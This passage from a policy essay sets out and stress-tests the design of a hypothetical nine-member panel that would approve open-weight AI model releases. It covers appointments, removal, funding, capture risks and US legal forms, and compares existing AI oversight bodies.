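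Embedded evaluators could solve a serious problem, because they would see experiments that a developer might leave out of its application. But they would depend on the developer every day for computer accounts, desks and working relationships. If Brandt, the virologist from the earlier examples, were one of them, the company could sideline her without dismissing her, by moving important meetings or taking three weeks to approve her access to a new model. Her contract should therefore be with an outside body, and the developer should have to justify any loss of access to that body within a day or two of the loss. A limit on later employment would matter even more for her than for a panel member who visits twice a year.

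If a federal official held Amodei's proposed power to block training, the president could probably dismiss that official at will. A developer with allies in the White House might be much more comfortable with such a law than its competitors would be.

The table compares the bodies as they stand, along with FINRA. "None fixed" means that no public rule guarantees a minimum period of service.

| Body | Main job | Who appoints | Term | Who can end a member's service | Who pays | Who controls its findings |
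|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (its director) | Tests models | Commerce Department, subject to the White House | None fixed | The administration, at will | Congress, plus a federal loan | The administration |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models | UK government | None fixed | UK government | UK government | The institute and its department; developers, in their own reports |
| EU scientific panel | Advises and sends alerts | European Commission | Two years, renewable | European Commission, at the latest by not renewing | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office receives its alerts |
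| UN scientific panel | Summarizes research | General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Three years | No single government | United Nations | The panel |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt OpenAI's releases | OpenAI's nonprofit board | None fixed | The same board | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's trust | Chooses most directors | Sitting trustees, after consulting the company | One year | Sitting trustees, by not re-electing | Trustees have no financial stake | It does not review models |
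| Google's 2019 council | Was to advise on ethics | Google | None fixed | Google, by closing it | Google | It never met |
| FINRA | Polices stockbrokers | Member firms and FINRA's own board | Three years | Among others, the SEC, for misconduct and after a hearing | Member firms | FINRA, under the SEC's supervision |

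## A protected panel for open-weight releases, worked through

No AI review body today has all the protections that the evidence supports, so this section describes a hypothetical nine-member panel that does. The panel, which no organisation has proposed, combines rules that have worked elsewhere with corrected versions of rules that failed.

### The panel's rules

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Power | Nobody may publish the weights of a model above a tested capability threshold unless five members vote for it |
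| Seats | A minister, a national science academy and the legislature (by a three-fifths vote) choose three members each. Developers choose none |
| Terms | Nine years, once only. One term ends each year, and the three authorities take turns to fill the seat |
| Background | At most four members may have worked for a developer in the past five years |
| Removal | Only by three judges picked by lot, for taking money from an interested party, missing a third of hearings without good reason, leaking dangerous technical details, or long incapacity |
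| Later work | No pay from developers or chipmakers for two years after leaving. The panel pays the member's salary during that time |
| Money | Six years' costs in an account the panel controls, topped up each year by a levy |
| Empty seats | One of twelve reserves, picked by lot, sits in at once, and keeps the seat if the authority has not filled it after 90 days. Each authority names four reserves |
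| No quorum | With fewer than five members, the panel can approve nothing, and the ban on publication stays in force |

The three authorities also divide the first nine appointments, with first terms of one to nine years. Because the authorities take turns filling seats, a minister fills one or two in four years. If the minister's party also holds three-fifths of the legislature, the party fills at most three. A party that held both the ministry and that majority for eight years would fill five or six of the nine seats, so the design only delays a dominant party's control of the panel.

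Published proposals disagree about whether developers should have seats. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, would let developers elect some members of a private regulator's board, but independent members would outnumber those members by two or three. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants independent technical experts and representatives of the open-source community on the board of his proposed standards body, according to Fortune (2026). Industry members know the technology, and companies may accept rules more readily if they helped write them. Those are good reasons to include them on a body that writes general rules. But a release panel rules on one company's product, so a member elected by sellers of closed models would be voting on whether a free competitor to those models could be released.

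Proposals also differ on who should remove members. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a body of five to seven people, each removable only by a majority of their fellow members. Thomas would also leave removal to the board. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) is stricter. It would require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and would never allow removal for a substantive decision.

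Letting panel members remove each other keeps ministers and companies out of the decision, but a simple majority is risky on a panel that can block a product, because five allies on a panel of nine could expel the other four. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a body that would judge whether companies had shown who can stop a dangerous decision, but would not rule on models. There would be much less to gain from capturing it.

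### A new government dismisses everyone

Suppose a minister sends dismissal letters to all nine members on his first day in office. If courts enforce the removal rule, the letters have no effect, because only the three judges can remove anyone.

If courts do not enforce the removal rule, the members lose their jobs, but the minister still can't get a model approved alone, because he chooses only three replacements and a release needs five votes. The academy could reappoint the three people it chose before. Dividing the seats therefore protects the panel's rulings even when the removal rule fails. It protects the members less well, since Brandt, the virologist from the earlier examples, would still lose her salary and might soften a ruling to avoid that.

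None of these rules can stop the legislature from repealing the law that created the panel, and the ban on publication with it.

### A developer threatens to stop paying

At the $30 million a year assumed earlier, the panel's account starts with $180 million. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, so the annual budget might cover twenty engineers, the nine members and some computing. If a company that supplied a fifth of the levy stopped paying, the panel would lose $6 million a year, and the account could cover that loss for thirty years. If everyone stopped paying, the panel would have six years to find other money.

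Rosenbacke and colleagues would also let no single funder contribute more than a fifth. They ask for only two years of funding in advance, which is short for members serving nine-year terms.

Proposals differ on who should pay. Hassabis would have the leading developers fund his body. Thomas prefers a charge on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to all their customers. This would weaken any single developer's hold and raise money from the use of foreign and open-weight models on American servers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that industry money should not pay for defining what counts as safe, but that companies should fund shared testing tools. It compares developers who fund their own evaluators with the issuers of securities who paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A release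 panel could combine the last two proposals, with taxpayers funding the work on the capability threshold and a computing levy funding the tests.

Advance funding does not protect the panel if its power rests on a contract. A developer that expects the panel to refuse a release can leave the agreement instead of withholding money, and the panel would then be funded but have no releases to review.

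### Appointments are blocked for two years

A single authority can do little damage by refusing to appoint. The authorities take turns, so each has at most one seat expire in any two-year period, and a reserve fills that seat if the authority does not.

The reserves matter more if all three authorities stop appointing. Without reserves, the panel would have seven members after two years. If each member also had a 10 per cent chance of leaving early in any year, the panel would have about a 13 per cent chance of falling below five by then.

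The reserves also protect applicants, because empty seats make refusals more likely even when the panel still has a quorum. A release needs five votes however many seats are filled. If each member independently has a 60 per cent chance of approving a particular model, a full panel would approve it about 73 per cent of the time, but a panel of seven would do so only about 42 per cent of the time.

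A governing party with just under three-fifths of the legislature might exploit this rule. Because its own minister named a third of the reserves, it might refuse every compromise candidate and let the seat be filled by lot.

### Four members leave for jobs at developers

If four members resigned in the same month, any one of the remaining five could block every release until reserves filled the empty seats. The limit on members' backgrounds means five members would remain even if everyone who had recently worked for a developer left. But the panel might then have nobody who had seen from the inside how a developer tests its models.

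The two-year ban stops the four from starting their new jobs immediately, but Brandt could still vote with a later job in mind. A developer in another country might ignore the ban.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends waiting periods for people who move from companies to auditors and for those who move back. This is sensible for auditing firms that can hire many people. A nine-member panel that required a long wait before joining would lose much of its small pool of candidates, so this design limits the number of former employees instead.

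Members may also resign in protest. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of the outside ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. This effectively ended the board and freed the company from its reviewers. On the illustrative panel, reserve members would replace those who resigned and the ban on unapproved releases would continue, so a developer would gain nothing by provoking resignations.

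### A captured member refuses to go

The judges can remove a member who is caught secretly taking a developer's money, but they cannot remove her just for voting in that developer's favor every time, so a member who does that may stay for years.

One such member can do only limited damage. If the other eight vote independently and are each as likely to approve as to refuse, they would split evenly about 27 per cent of the time, and only then would her vote decide the result. The equivalent figure for a five-member panel, calculated earlier, is 37.5 per cent.

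Several members may also move closer to the industry at the same time. The Council on Foreign Relations article calls this "composition drift" and says it remains a worry even at FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator, where public members hold a majority. If five of the nine members drifted, they could keep their majority for up to five years, depending on whose terms ended first.

Fellow members would be better than the judges at removing a single captured colleague, because they would notice her behavior long before anyone could prove a payment. But they would be much worse if a majority were captured, because that majority could expel its critics. Leaving removal to the judges is safer, since one bad vote in nine would do less harm than such a majority.

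### The same panel as a federal, state or private body

The attacks show what the rules can do when somebody enforces them. In the United States, that depends heavily on the panel's legal form.

| Form | Rules that survive | Who holds the stronger remaining lever |
|---|---|---|
| Federal body with the final say | The five-vote rule, the ban on unapproved releases, and advance funding until Congress takes it back | Politicians: the president can dismiss any member and nominates every successor |
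| State body | Potentially all of them, if the state's constitution allows | Politicians: Congress can override the state's law |
| Private body under a trust or contract | All of them, for developers that sign | Developers: they can refuse to sign, or leave |

A federal panel loses its removal rule after *Trump v. Slaughter*. It also loses the divided seats and the reserves, because the Constitution does not let an academy or a lottery appoint senior federal officials. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, observes that the rival plans from Senator Bernie Sanders, Senator John Thune and the Treasury all end with an official whom the president can fire. A developer with friends in the White House would therefore not need its own means of influencing the panel. The five-vote rule and Senate confirmation would still stop a president from getting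 a release approved by three loyal members, but the Congressional Research Service warns that voting rules of this kind can greatly reduce an agency's ability to act quickly, or at all.

A state could keep almost the whole design, with its governor taking the minister's place. Congress could still override the state's law, but that requires a vote in both houses, which is harder than dismissing a federal official by letter. Until Congress acted, this would probably be the best-protected public panel available in the United States. Its main weakness would be that developers could avoid it by publishing from outside the state.

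A private panel can have every rule in the table, and Thomas points out that the president could not remove its board members. But its powers would come from contracts, which developers can refuse to sign. Schuett and colleagues expect that few companies would accept an outside board with binding powers, and that the worst legal consequence of ignoring one would be liability for breach of contract. A company might willingly pay the damages to go ahead with an important launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a contract "binds least when it matters most", because a company facing a costly stop can withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad.

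Some additions would make leaving harder. The contract could require two years' notice and let an outside enforcer ask a court to block a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers and cloud providers refuse to deal with companies that reject supervision. They also suggest that binding stops take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that none has to slow down alone. Those measures would do little to stop a developer in another country from publishing a model if it has its own computers.

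Three developers are already planning a private body, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to a report by The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). They had wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. It is unclear from the reports what the body could do to a company that broke its rules. Its founders compete with many of the companies that publish open weights, and if they choose its board, it will fail the most basic test in the table. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, argues from the history of finance that such bodies can help in limited ways but are no substitute for public oversight.

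Accounting standards boards combine private members with public backing. The body that wrote international accounting standards was, in Gadinis's words, "a club" until American regulators refused to recognize its rules. In 2001 its board members became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began drawing salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has had a veto over who joins the board but, according to Gadinis, over nothing else. The United States has a similar board. According to NTIA, a technology policy agency in the Commerce Department, securities regulators recognize that board's standards as long as it meets criteria set by law.

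This arrangement would transfer only partly to model releases. Accounting boards write general standards, and other people apply them to each company. A release panel could likewise write the standard for a safe release, but its decision on a particular model could legally bind a developer only if a federal agency had final authority over it. The president could then pressure that agency. Under Thomas's plan, the supervising agency could also veto new board members and would approve the budget.

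Thomas leaves open-weight models to the supervising agency, because their developers have no incentive to comply with American requirements. The agency would keep a register of cleared models, and American companies could deploy only those models and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. That would limit commercial use, but anyone could still download the weights of a model that failed. Decisions about open weights would rest with an agency whose head the president can dismiss, while the better-protected private board would handle closed models, which a developer can withdraw.

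### What the protections cost

Strict voting rules slow the panel down. The 37 model families that Paskov and colleagues reviewed came out over sixteen months, or about 28 a year. Google's proposal allows up to thirty days for a review before release. At that release rate, the panel would have two or three reviews under way at any time if each took thirty days, and four or five if each took sixty. Its members would probably have to work full-time, which none of the outside boards that Schuett and colleagues studied seemed to require.

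The capability threshold reduces the panel's workload. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on a model's assessed risk, and the panel could similarly let developers publish weaker models after notifying its staff. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body can extend. Staff could likewise hold back a suspicious model for fourteen days, and the panel's members would decide whether to extend the hold.

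Requiring more votes to approve a release would make dangerous approvals rarer, but Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. In the earlier example, requiring six votes instead of five would cut a full panel's chance of approving the model from 73 to 48 per cent. It would also make safe models harder to approve, so five is a reasonable compromise.

Nine-year terms risk leaving the panel with outdated knowledge. Thomas thinks board members need judgement and skill in challenging companies more than scientific eminence, because staff would do the technical work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise, and suggest that organisations combine their specialists when no single organisation has enough expertise. These views are compatible if one group tests the models and another votes on them. The panel could hire non-voting technical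 advisers on two-year contracts, while members served for nine years. At least a few members must still be able to tell when the staff are wrong.

The loss of democratic control is the hardest drawback to reduce. Voters could not remove Brandt for a bad ruling, and no elected official could reverse it. The legislature could still raise or lower the capability threshold for all future models, so politicians would set general policy and the panel would decide individual cases. That would not satisfy someone who agrees with Chief Justice Roberts that the people who apply the law should answer to an elected president.

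Publishing votes and reasons would help outsiders judge the panel. Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a formal chance to correct factual errors, but no influence over the conclusions. Protected officials can be timid as well as overbearing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want supervisors to record decisions not to act, so that others can review them.

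A developer should be able to apply again after a refusal, but only with new evidence. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of passing each review, five unrestricted attempts would give it a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once.

### If only two or three protections are available

Divided appointments are the most valuable protection because they stop a minister from filling the panel with people who agree with him, whom every other rule would then protect. Even a minister who can dismiss members cannot pick enough replacements to approve a release.

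The next protection is a ban on publishing a model without five votes from the panel. With this ban, people who want a model released gain nothing by emptying the panel or cutting its budget. The ban would be nearly useless alone, because a minister who chose all nine members would have the five votes. People who want to keep models closed could still use those tactics to block releases, but a later panel can correct a wrongful refusal.

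The third choice should be removal only by an outside tribunal. There is stronger evidence that single, non-renewable terms change behavior, but it comes from European judges whose governments already could not dismiss them. A ban on reappointment after nine years does little for a member whom a minister can fire at any time. Melton and Ginsburg found that selection and removal rules work in combination, which also supports pairing the tribunal with divided appointments.

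Single terms rank fourth. Advance funding ranks fifth because a budget cut usually takes longer to hurt the panel than a dismissal does. The ban on later jobs ranks sixth because, although it addresses the developers' best remaining way to influence members, a company willing to wait can hire them once the ban ends. Reserve members matter least once the seats are divided among appointing authorities, since no single authority can then leave many seats empty.

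The protections rank differently for a private panel, because the president cannot dismiss its members and the developer's easiest way to avoid the panel is to withdraw from it. The most valuable protection is an outsider's right to get a court order blocking a release the panel has forbidden, combined with a long notice period before the developer can withdraw. Appointments the developer does not control rank second, and funding paid in advance ranks third.
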